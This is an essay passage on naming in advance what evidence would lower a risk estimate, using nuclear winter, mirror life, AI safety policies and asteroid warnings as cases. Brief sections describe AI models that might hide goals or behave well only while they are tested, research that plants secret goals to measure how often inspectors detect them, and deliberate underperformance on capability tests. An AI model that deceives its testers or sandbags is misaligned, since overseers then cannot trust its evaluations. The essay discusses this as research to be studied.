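Researchers can measure the separate steps much sooner. Casagrande's team has been watching people work in real and simulated settings to see how often they spill things or skip a protocol. Such studies can't capture everything. Casagrande gives the example of a worker who knows she may be infected and travels anyway. But the studies could measure how often people fail to notice an exposure, which greatly affects Fouchier's estimate. Suppose staff went through 300 staged exposures without knowing when to expect them. If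 they noticed every one, critics could reasonably accept that fewer than 1% go unnoticed, and drugs and quarantine might then cut the risk of spread by a factor of 100. If staff missed 30, the factor would be only about 10, and Fouchier would have to raise his estimate roughly a thousandfold.

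## Does it help to name in advance what would lower the estimate?

Neither camp in the gain-of-function dispute named a result that would change its members' minds. If they had, outsiders could have waited for the result and seen whether they changed their minds. A precommitted falsifier is a possible result that someone names before the outcome is known, promising to lower their estimate by a stated amount if it occurs. The promise makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away, but only if the test could have gone the other way. It is least useful for dangers that people expect to stay hidden until late.

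### What the promise should contain

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 20%. She announces that she will lower her estimate to 8% if a particular experiment finds no effect by the end of 2028, and that three named scientists from outside her field will decide whether the experiment was sound. If she hadn't named the result, she could decide afterwards which findings matter. Without a date, she could always wait for more data. If she hadn't said how far she would lower her estimate, she could move from 20% to 19.5% and say she kept her word. And if she judged the experiment herself, she could decide it was badly run.

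She should also say what she will do if the experiment does find an effect. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't, the averaging rule leaves only one answer, which is to rise to 28%:

(40% × 8%) + (60% × 28%) = 20%

These figures also show how good she thinks the test is. They imply a 16% chance that the experiment would find no effect if the catastrophe is coming, and a 46% chance if it isn't. A critic who thinks those probabilities are wrong can object now, before anyone knows which side the objection will help.

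Promising in advance to lower the estimate if an experiment turns out a certain way doesn't make the experiment stronger evidence. But if researchers publish figures that imply a likelihood ratio of about 1/3 for that result, they will find it hard to argue two years later that the result was equally likely whether or not the danger was real.

Naming in advance what would lower an estimate means little if that evidence is very unlikely to appear. Someone who says "I would worry less if someone proved mathematically that this technology is safe" has risked almost nothing if they give such a proof a one-in-a-thousand chance. Opponents who study a risk together have tried to measure how much the answer to each question would change their estimates, which helps to identify promises like this. Some funders have also offered prizes to anyone who changes the funders' minds.

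A promise can also turn out to be mistaken. If the laboratory's freezer failed in 2027, the researcher can't believe 8% just because she said she would. It makes more sense to promise what she will publish than what she will believe. When the date comes, she either states the lower figure or explains in public what was wrong with the promise, and the judges comment. Outsiders can then count how often she has to explain.

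### When an excuse is a good one

The philosopher Karl Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it could have been refuted in 1919. It predicted that starlight would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds as it passed the sun, twice what Newton's physics implied, and astronomers could measure this during an eclipse. Popper contrasted it with the psychology of Alfred Adler. An Adlerian could say that a man who drowned a child felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who died trying to save the child also felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper concluded that scientists should agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

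Imre Lakatos thought this was too strict if taken literally, because nobody can test a theory without relying on other assumptions. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so they assumed another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan and never found.

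These excuses were of the same kind, and both were reasonable when astronomers made them. The excuse about Uranus led to a new prediction that came true. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs keep predicting new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if the repairs only explain away failures. He set no deadline, which is a drawback for anyone who has to decide about a danger this year. But his distinction gives a useful rule for broken promises. A researcher who says that a test didn't count should also say what her explanation predicts next.

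The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), asks how hard the test was to pass. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw, had there been one. If the claim is that a danger is small, the test must have been likely to give a worrying result if the danger were large. The mouse experiments on recombinant DNA did well by this standard, because polyoma infects mice so easily. (Mayo doesn't think that scientists should attach probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not endorse the arithmetic here.)

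The table shows three invented tests for someone who starts at 20%.

| Test | Chance of a reassuring result if the danger is real | Chance of a reassuring result if it isn't | Estimate after a reassuring result | Estimate after a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5% | 80% | 1.5% | 54% |
| Weak | 60% | 80% | 16% | 33% |
| Danger that hides | 95% | 99% | 19% | 56% |

### Dangers that stay hidden

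The last row is the hard case, a danger that would almost certainly show no signs until late. A year without signs is only weak evidence against such a danger. Twenty reassuring results would lower the estimate to about 10% if they were independent. They would not be, because if one test can miss the danger, the next probably can too, so the estimate should fall by less.

Some people who worry about AI think a system with bad goals might behave well for as long as people were testing it. Critics answer that nobody could falsify this theory, because its believers will take bad behaviour as confirmation and dismiss good behaviour as cunning. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* gives the critics some support. The interviewee, an anonymous computer science professor who works on alignment at a major AI laboratory, put the chance that AI causes human extinction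 by 2100 at 25%, and agreed that facts about what current systems can do were not very important to this view. The professor also conceded that the evidence was weaker than people normally require for expensive policies, and "easier to spoof", but believed it anyway, partly because the counterarguments were so poor.

The best reply is that some real dangers do stay hidden. A person with HIV can feel well for ten years, so feeling well is poor evidence of not having it. Doctors made the infection testable by developing a blood test that checks for the cause, without waiting for symptoms.

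AI researchers have begun to try something similar by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking a separate team to find it. This shows how severe a test the team's inspection is. Suppose inspectors find 90% of planted goals and wrongly accuse 5% of ordinary models. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a new model had a hidden goal should lower that estimate to about 2.6% after a clean inspection. If inspectors would catch only 30% of goals that arise by accident, because these are harder to find, the estimate should drop only to about 16%. Researchers can debate which detection rate is right and run more experiments to find out.

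People can use this reply only if they will accept the result. Someone who says the danger hides and also dismisses every method of looking for it has no way left to learn. Good behaviour is still evidence of safety, though the figures in the table make it very weak evidence.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model deliberately does badly in tests of dangerous abilities, testers should either find a way round the deception or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. Assuming the upper limit is sensible when choosing safeguards, but it can't provide a reason to lower an estimate of the danger.

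### The first forecasts of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the Earth. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that a war involving several thousand megatons of explosions could lower temperatures on land to between −15°C and −25°C. For this to happen, the cities had to burn and produce a lot of soot, and the soot had to rise high without being washed out by rain and stay up for months.

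In *The Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983), then the best-known astronomer in America, told the readers of a Sunday newspaper magazine that even a small nuclear war could have devastating effects on the climate. The article appeared in October, before the journal paper, which came out two days before Christmas (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*). Scientists were also warning that they could not exclude human extinction.

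The 1983 model was one-dimensional. It tracked smoke and heat only vertically and had no winds, seasons or proper oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans released stored heat and rain removed more of the smoke. *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) reported much milder cooling and gave the original apocalyptic conclusions a very low probability. Schneider had taken the danger seriously from the start, so this was a real downward revision. People began to speak of a "nuclear autumn", a phrase that makes it easy to miss what Thompson and Schneider also stressed, that even the milder cooling could ruin harvests.

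### Sagan and the burning oil wells

In January 1991 Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells if war began. Sagan said on television that the smoke might have effects like those of a nuclear winter. He compared them to those of the 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer". He thought the danger was great enough to affect the war plans. Iraqi troops then lit about 600 wells, which burned for months.

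The global effects never came, as Sagan later admitted in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), quoted in American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018). It was pitch black at noon around the Persian Gulf and temperatures there dropped by 4 to 6°C, but "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared." Most of the smoke rose to about 3,000 metres, and a little to about 6,000. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on television, wrote afterwards for the Independent Institute that the smoke had rained out after a few days. Singer was also wrong about the height, having expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres, but he was right that the effects would not be global.

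Sagan had predicted a result that people could check within a year. But he hadn't said what it would mean for nuclear winter if he was wrong, so people on each side could decide that afterwards. American Thinker, a conservative opinion site, says the oil well fires "falsified" the 1983 scenario. Defenders of the theory say that burning oil wells differ from burning cities.

Suppose two people each gave the theory a 50% chance before the fires, and thought there was a 95% chance that the smoke would stay low if the theory was wrong. One agreed with Sagan that smoke from the wells would behave much like smoke from cities, and gave only a 20% chance that it would stay low if the theory was right. When the smoke stayed low, her estimate should have fallen to about 17%. The other thought that scattered wells burn too weakly to push smoke very high, and gave an 85% chance that it would stay low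 even if the theory was right. His estimate should have fallen only to about 47%.

There is some physical reason to treat city fires differently from oil-well fires, since a burning city releases heat over a wide area at once and can create a stronger updraft. But in January Sagan had spoken as if the two were comparable. By that reasoning, he should have either lowered his estimate of nuclear winter substantially or explained why the comparison was wrong.

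Other scientists had less to retract than Sagan. In *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires* (Johnston's Archive, 1991), a sceptic traced the forecast to an exaggerated special case in the 1983 paper and added that some of Sagan's co-authors had publicly called his claims unfounded. An outsider who treated the forecast as the field's estimate was relying on the view of its most famous member.

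The fires tested more than the height of the smoke. Zimmer (1992) reports that the nuclear winter researchers had assumed that 75 to 90% of the smoke would stay in the air, because they believed that oily soot wouldn't mix well with water. Rain matters much less if the smoke gets above the weather, so this assumption is linked to the one about height, but the fires were evidence against both. They also supported the claim that thick smoke cools the ground beneath it. They didn't test how much soot a burning city would produce, or how long it would last in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather.

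The 1986 calculations were therefore better evidence for a lower estimate than the failed forecast was, because oceans hold heat no matter what is burning, while burning oil wells may not behave like burning cities.

One scientist told Zimmer that it was hard, on camera, to keep a forecast attached to its conditions. "You get saddled with one prediction," the scientist said, "and it's hard to back out." A written promise made in advance would also have helped with this, since reporters could have read the conditions later.

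### Why the worry came back

The defence that wells aren't cities did lead to a new prediction. If a fire is big and hot enough, its smoke should reach the stratosphere, where sunlight will warm the soot and lift it further. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of this after Canadian forest fires in 2017. By Lakatos's standard, the defence looks more like the prediction of Neptune than that of Vulcan. But those fires produced a tiny fraction of the smoke the models assume for a large war, and forest fires don't show how much soot would come from concrete, asphalt and plastic.

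Newer climate models have also raised concern. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found that soot from a large war could cause severe cooling for years, longer than the 1980s models could simulate. Joshua Coupe and colleagues got a similar result in 2019 with a more detailed model, and found summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Both studies started with 150 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied how soot would get there in a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and concluded in 2018 that much less would reach that height. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

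Congress asked in 2021 for an independent assessment of nuclear war's environmental effects. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), a committee of experts from many disciplines wrote the report, which came out in June 2025. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds major uncertainties and missing data at every step from the explosions to the effects on people. It recommends that several groups run their models on the same problems and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. That is advice about what to study, and it is a mistake to quote it as a lower estimate of the danger.

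The proposed comparisons would be a good place for teams to commit in advance to what would change their estimates. Before the next large forest fire, each team could publish how high it expects the smoke from a fire of a given size to rise, and how much it would change its estimate for a burning city if it were wrong. Satellite measurements would show whether the predictions were right. Forests are an imperfect substitute for cities, but the teams could argue about how imperfect before they knew which team the result would favor.

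### What would reassure people about mirror life?

In all known life, proteins are made from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) warned that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences work by recognising molecules of the usual shape. Viruses and other predators of bacteria might not attack it either. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

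This warning was easier to believe because most of the authors had started out sceptical, and some had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves, so raising their estimate set back their own plans. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

They also said what would change their minds again. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers," and they asked other scientists to look for mistakes. But they didn't name an experiment that could provide this evidence, or a person who would decide whether it was compelling. They gave no probability, so there is no figure to lower. They also set no date, though they thought nobody was likely to be able to make mirror life for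 at least a decade, which leaves time for tests.

They could have been more specific, because several steps of their argument can be tested without a mirror bacterium. For example, they say that a mirror bacterium would grow as well as an ordinary one on nutrients that have no handedness. Researchers could therefore give ordinary bacteria only those nutrients, in the amounts found in human blood, and see whether they multiply. If the bacteria hardly grew, an accidental infection would look less likely.

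The authors already answer that result by arguing that someone could engineer a mirror bacterium to eat ordinary glucose. This is a fair point about deliberate misuse, but it is weaker for accidents. A good promise would be to lower the estimate for accidents by a stated amount if the bacterium grows poorly, and to leave the estimate for misuse unchanged. The authors also suggest studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system, and they could make similar promises about those experiments.

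Institutions have since acted quickly on the warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on possible misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. At a 2025 conference commemorating the original Asilomar meeting, scientists and others signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

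That wording is slightly stricter than the 2024 version, because research now has to rule out "severe" risks as well as "extraordinary" ones, but it still doesn't name an experiment. The signers have a reasonable defence, since the possible harm is enormous and irreversible and the benefits look small. They might support a ban even if they thought the chance of disaster was one in 10,000. If so, they should say it, because a scientist who spends five years showing that the chance is only one in 1,000 ought to know beforehand that this won't be enough.

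### Thresholds at AI companies

AI developers have written the most detailed promises of any field in this section. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. The policies typically name a dangerous ability and commit the company to adding stronger safeguards if a model acquires it. Outsiders can check this kind of promise to act more easily than a promise to believe something.

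One such threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Testers were to compare what such people could do using the model with what they could do using the 2023 internet, given money and up to a year. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

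In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including programs that block dangerous answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. It said it would keep testing and "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

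The condition for tightening the protections was fairly demanding, because failing to show that the model was safe was enough to trigger it. The condition for relaxing them was much vaguer. Anthropic gave no test result that would lead it to remove the protections, set no date for deciding, and left the judgement to itself. The word "may" meant that it could keep them even if it decided they were unnecessary. So an outsider can't infer from the protections staying on how dangerous Anthropic thought the model was.

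When Anthropic announced a new version of the policy in February 2026, it said it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic 2026). Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. A model that fails such a test probably can't help much with a weapon, so failure used to be good evidence of safety. But passing doesn't show that a model could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

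This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial shows that an old model gives dangerous help, newer and stronger models probably do too, but a finding that the old model is harmless may not hold for its successor. A developer whose models keep improving therefore has a legitimate reason to tighten safeguards more readily than it relaxes them.

A similar problem affected another threshold, for automating a junior AI researcher's work. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

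### Rules for relaxing

Current frameworks explain when safeguards must be added more clearly than when they may be removed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" against the danger that led the company to activate safeguards in 2025, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify weaker ones. The company says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance because, it said, they might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

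Anthropic has still loosened some safeguards and thresholds, but by changing the policy. In 2024 it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the company had first considered, did not need the stricter protections, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for more testing. In May 2025, the month of the activation, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Both changes may have been right. Anthropic gave reasons for them in the policy's log, which is much better than giving none, but nobody had said beforehand which results would lead to them.

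*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment, though one reader wondered whether it had technically broken any. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favorable to the 2026 rewrite. The research group argued that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company won't follow, but feared that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

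The clearest rules for lowering safeguards concern competitors. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without similar protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach, has a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Both rules apply when the world has become more dangerous, so outsiders can't use them to work out what would happen if a model turned out to be less dangerous than the company had feared.

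OpenAI sets some test scores in advance. If a new model stays below them, the company's safety group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold and needs no further action. But the group can also weigh other evidence, and company leaders make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that rival's policy, criticizes it for also relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic now plans reviews by outsiders with no financial stake in the company, and requires one in some circumstances, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide.

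Safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company gains by deciding that its product is safe. This is a good argument for making safeguards hard to relax, since a strict rule partly offsets that incentive. But a strict rule can still specify what evidence would justify relaxing them. If it doesn't, the company can claim to have such evidence whenever the safeguards become inconvenient, and its safety researchers can dismiss real evidence of safety for as long as they like.

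A better rule for the weapons threshold might begin with a laboratory trial. The company would publish the plan before recruiting anyone, and an outside panel would compare beginners who use the model with beginners who use only the 2023 internet. If the model's users completed at most 5% more of the steps by a fixed date, and the trial was large enough to detect a bigger difference, the company would relax the safeguards on that model and on weaker ones. If they completed 20% more, it would tighten them. Stronger models would keep their safeguards until they had their own trial. The 5% and 20% are invented, and choosing the real thresholds would be the hardest part, but the company could do it before it knew the result.

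## Why can asteroid researchers withdraw a warning within days?

On 11 March 1998, Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and had a small chance of hitting it. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations. An impact by an asteroid that size could kill hundreds of millions of people. The story made headlines around the world, and Marsden withdrew the warning late the next day.

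The planetary scientist Clark Chapman argued in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (1998) that the scare never had any basis. Marsden held other astronomers' measurements for up to a month before releasing them, so nobody else could check his result against the full data, and he didn't ask anyone to. Once he released them, scientists in Pasadena and Helsinki found within hours that the chance of an impact was essentially zero. Chapman says that two astronomers asked Marsden for a correction that same evening and he refused. NASW's *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System* gives a more sympathetic account, reporting that he was busy with television interviews and heard about the new result from reporters.

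On 12 March, astronomers found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, which showed that it would miss Earth by about 600,000 miles. Marsden cited these photographs as his reason for changing the prediction. But *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028*, a statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, noted that the laboratory's scientists had already calculated a zero chance of impact without them. Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, replied that his centre had prompted the search for the old images, and called this "science working at its best". He may be right about the search, but his explanation left the public thinking that new evidence had overturned a reasonable warning, when colleagues had found a mistake in it. Researchers who lower an estimate should say whether they are responding to new evidence or correcting a mistake.

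Chapman wanted astronomers to share their data as fast as possible and check alarming results with each other before announcing them. They now do both. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), NASA's review of a more recent alarm, describes three centres that calculate impact chances separately: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and an Italian one called NEODyS. When the danger passes a certain level, the centres alert each other and verify the result before posting it.

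### The Torino scale

Astronomers rate each threatening asteroid from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The scale's original wording frightened people. In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, Donald Yeomans of NASA complained that the agency seemed to the public to predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day, which hurt its credibility. In 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions of the levels but kept the method of calculating them. MIT News reported that the description of levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". NASA now tells readers that new observations of a level 1 asteroid "very likely will lead to re-assignment to Level 0".

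NASA can say that an asteroid's estimated chance of impact will probably fall to zero without breaking the averaging rule, which requires today's estimate to equal the probability-weighted average of possible later estimates. A small chance that the estimate will rise to certainty balances the likely fall. With the new wording, readers know that a fall to zero is the normal outcome, so it doesn't look like an admission of error.

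### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table gives NASA's figures, taken from Borzych, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the formal notices of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies.

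| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and ESA meet to discuss the rising chance |
| 27 January | 1% | The asteroid reaches level 3, the highest for any since 2004 |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations after the full moon halve the chance |
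| 20 February | Below 1% | More large telescopes report |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN withdraws the warning |

IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), was in force for 26 days, but the estimated chance of impact fell from its peak to almost nothing in only six. IAWN's final notice (2025) reported that all three centres put the chance at 0.004%.

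### Why the chance rose before it fell

Astronomers often know an asteroid's path well but not how far along it the asteroid will be on a given day. Its possible positions then form a long, thin strip. If a strip 100 Earth diameters long contains the Earth and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1%.

Suppose new observations shorten the strip to 30 diameters. There is a 30% chance that the Earth is still inside, and the chance of an impact is then 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Otherwise it is zero. The average hasn't changed:

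(30% × 3.3%) + (70% × 0%) = 1%

The strip usually shrinks a little at a time. If each night's data removes a tenth of it, the estimate has a 90% chance of rising slightly and a 10% chance of dropping to zero. After eleven nights, the strip is about 31 diameters long. Of 100 asteroids that started at 1%, about 31 would now be at 3.2%, and only one of those would hit the Earth. Honest estimates therefore usually rise steadily and then collapse. ESA said so publicly on the day its estimate peaked at 2.8%.

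NASA's orbit specialist, Davide Farnocchia, also forecast how the estimate would change. On 4 February, two weeks before it peaked, he told an IAWN meeting that the chance of impact would probably drop below 0.1%, but could exceed 20% in the worst case. His slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), plot several simulated paths the estimate might take. Because he made this forecast before the estimate fell, nobody could reasonably say that astronomers had invented an explanation afterwards.

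### The Moon took another year

As the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth fell, the estimated chance of it hitting the Moon rose. The figure for the Moon was 1.7% when NASA gave the all-clear for the Earth, and it reached 4.3% in June 2025. By then no telescope on the ground could see the asteroid, and none would be able to until 2028.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to reproduce the lunar estimate. The asteroid's expected position was 269,000 km from the Earth, measured in one fixed direction, with a standard error of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true figure was between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and width has about 4.2% of its area between those limits, close to NASA's estimate of 4.3%.

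In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid. The expected position moved to 280,610 km and the standard error shrank to 720 km, so the nearest position that would lead to an impact was 28 standard errors away. De Wit and colleagues concluded that the asteroid would miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, and that it could not hit the Earth in the next 100 years either.

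The photographs also tested the method. The asteroid appeared half a standard error from where the old orbit had placed it, which is good evidence that the calculations are sound. The absence of impacts is much weaker evidence. Only two asteroids have reached level 3 or above in the past 25 years, Apophis with a 2.7% chance of impact in 2004 and 2024 YR4 with a 3.1% chance. Even if both figures were exactly right, there was a 94% chance that both asteroids would miss.

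### Finding the big ones

Astronomers can greatly lower their estimate of the total danger by showing that most asteroids will not hit the Earth, though ruling out a single one changes it little. In 1998 Chapman wrote that about 2,000 asteroids at least a mile wide come near the Earth, that astronomers had found fewer than 10% of them, and that the chance of one hitting within 30 years was about 1 in 10,000. NASA's goal was to find 90% within a decade. If none of those was on course to hit, only the undiscovered 10% could still do so, and the estimated chance would fall to 1 in 100,000.

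The survey's reassurance was worth having because the survey could also have found an asteroid that was going to hit Earth. On Chapman's figures, the chance of this was about 9 in 100,000. The estimate could fall without any asteroid changing course because the danger had consisted largely of not knowing where the asteroids were.

By about 2010, NASA had found 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. Congress had already set a harder goal in 2005, to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, which NASA missed. NASA's spending on the work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, so the budget grew as the worst danger shrank. Moving on to smaller asteroids was reasonable, even if it also helped the budget, because they hit more often. Asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit about once every 5,000 years, according to Farnocchia, which is a 0.6% chance in 30 years.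 That is about 60 times the 1998 figure for mile-wide asteroids, though the damage would be local.

Warnings will probably become more common because two new telescopes should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. Most experts Borzych consulted expect more level 1 ratings, with guesses ranging from several a year to one a month. Asteroids will be no more dangerous than before, so the number of warnings would be a poor measure of the risk.

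### How the press and public took it

A case study from the Southwest Research Institute (1999) described the press that received the 1998 correction as "somewhat disenchanted with the astronomers' credibility". Coverage in 2025 seems to have gone better. Borzych examined 70 major articles and found that most reporting was factual, though one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include several extra countries, and smaller papers copied it. Borzych's review is NASA's assessment of its own publicity, but some of the coverage supports it. Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) began by reminding readers that astronomers had called this the most likely outcome.

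Press coverage sometimes lagged behind the revised estimates. Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) carries an editor's note explaining that NASA halved the record 3.1% estimate within hours of publication. A Bangladeshi news site ran the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026) more than six months after astronomers had ruled out a lunar impact.

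There is less evidence about how the public reacted. Reporters often asked why the number kept changing, and a scientist writing for Georgia Tech wondered whether accurate figures had been enough for people to understand the risk. Neither observation shows whether the episode raised or lowered public trust in astronomers.

Astronomers were more open about the probability of an impact than about some other things. NASA asked other organisations not to post maps of where the asteroid might land. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses*, Patrick Michel, who leads an ESA asteroid mission, says researchers didn't really tell the public how hard it would be to deflect the asteroid in under eight years, because "we were pretty sure the risk would be removed". They were right to be fairly sure, but at the peak there was about a 1 in 32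 chance that they would later have to explain the omission to people who had reason to feel misled.

### Why it works for asteroids

Astronomers have few reasons to defend a particular answer about one asteroid. The people who calculate its orbit keep their jobs whether or not it is dangerous, and they will soon have another to track. They do have some stake in the answer, since a famous near miss helps the field raise money, and NASA's review suggests hiring more staff. But astronomers issued a false alarm in 1998, when they had no more to gain from one than they did in 2025. The main differences in 2025 were that everyone could see the data and several groups checked the result.

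*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle et al., 2026) reports 504 observations from 63 stations. Observers deliberately overlapped their work so that nobody had to rely on one telescope. Outsiders could analyze the risk too, and *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a private group's own analysis. Anyone who had tried to keep the estimate high, or to lower it early, would have had to explain why other people got a different answer from the same measurements.

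The three centres are not fully independent. Around 21 January, NASA put the chance of impact at about 0.5%, ESA at 0.99% and NEODyS at 0.89%. Specialists from all three met on 22 and 23 January to find out why their estimates differed. According to Farnocchia's slides, they accepted small differences but agreed that "1% should be crossed at the same time". This avoided a confusing week in which only some centres had issued a warning, but it also means their agreement at 1% was partly arranged. They kept their own methods, and their peak estimates on 18 February still differed, at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

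Astronomers also turned down an early chance to reassure people about asteroid 2024 YR4. Four images from September 2016 covered the place where it would have been if it were on course to hit the Earth, and nobody could find it in them. But it would have been barely bright enough to see, and the images didn't meet the Minor Planet Center's written rules for when a missing asteroid counts as evidence, so astronomers kept the warning in place.

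None of this would have helped much without fast data. In 2004, a search of old images ruled out Apophis's most worrying potential impact within days. A radar measurement might have kept 2024 YR4 from reaching level 3, but the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. When the measurements stopped, the estimated chance of a lunar impact stayed at about 4% for most of a year, even though the same people were using the same methods and sharing data just as openly. Without the Webb telescope, they would have had to wait until 2028 to update it. American flu laboratories, by contrast, might need centuries to measure their infection rate precisely.

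## Do opponents who study a risk together come to agree?

Some people who disagree about the danger from AI have tried studying it together, because they can't wait a few nights for more measurements as astronomers usually can when they disagree about an asteroid. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents carry out a joint study and agree in advance which tests or questions would bear on their dispute. In 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks on one about AI. By the end they could explain each other's arguments well, but their estimates of the danger had barely moved.

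### How the method works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration because he disliked the usual way scientists argue, in which one side publishes a critique, the other replies and nobody concedes anything. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about when people make a certain mistake in judging probabilities, published a joint paper with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two men agreed on the experiments beforehand, and the paper included each man's interpretation of the results.

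If opponents have to agree on the test, neither can pick the method most likely to favour their side. A neutral arbiter makes it harder for either to adjust the analysis afterwards. Because they publish together, readers see one set of results along with any remaining disagreement.

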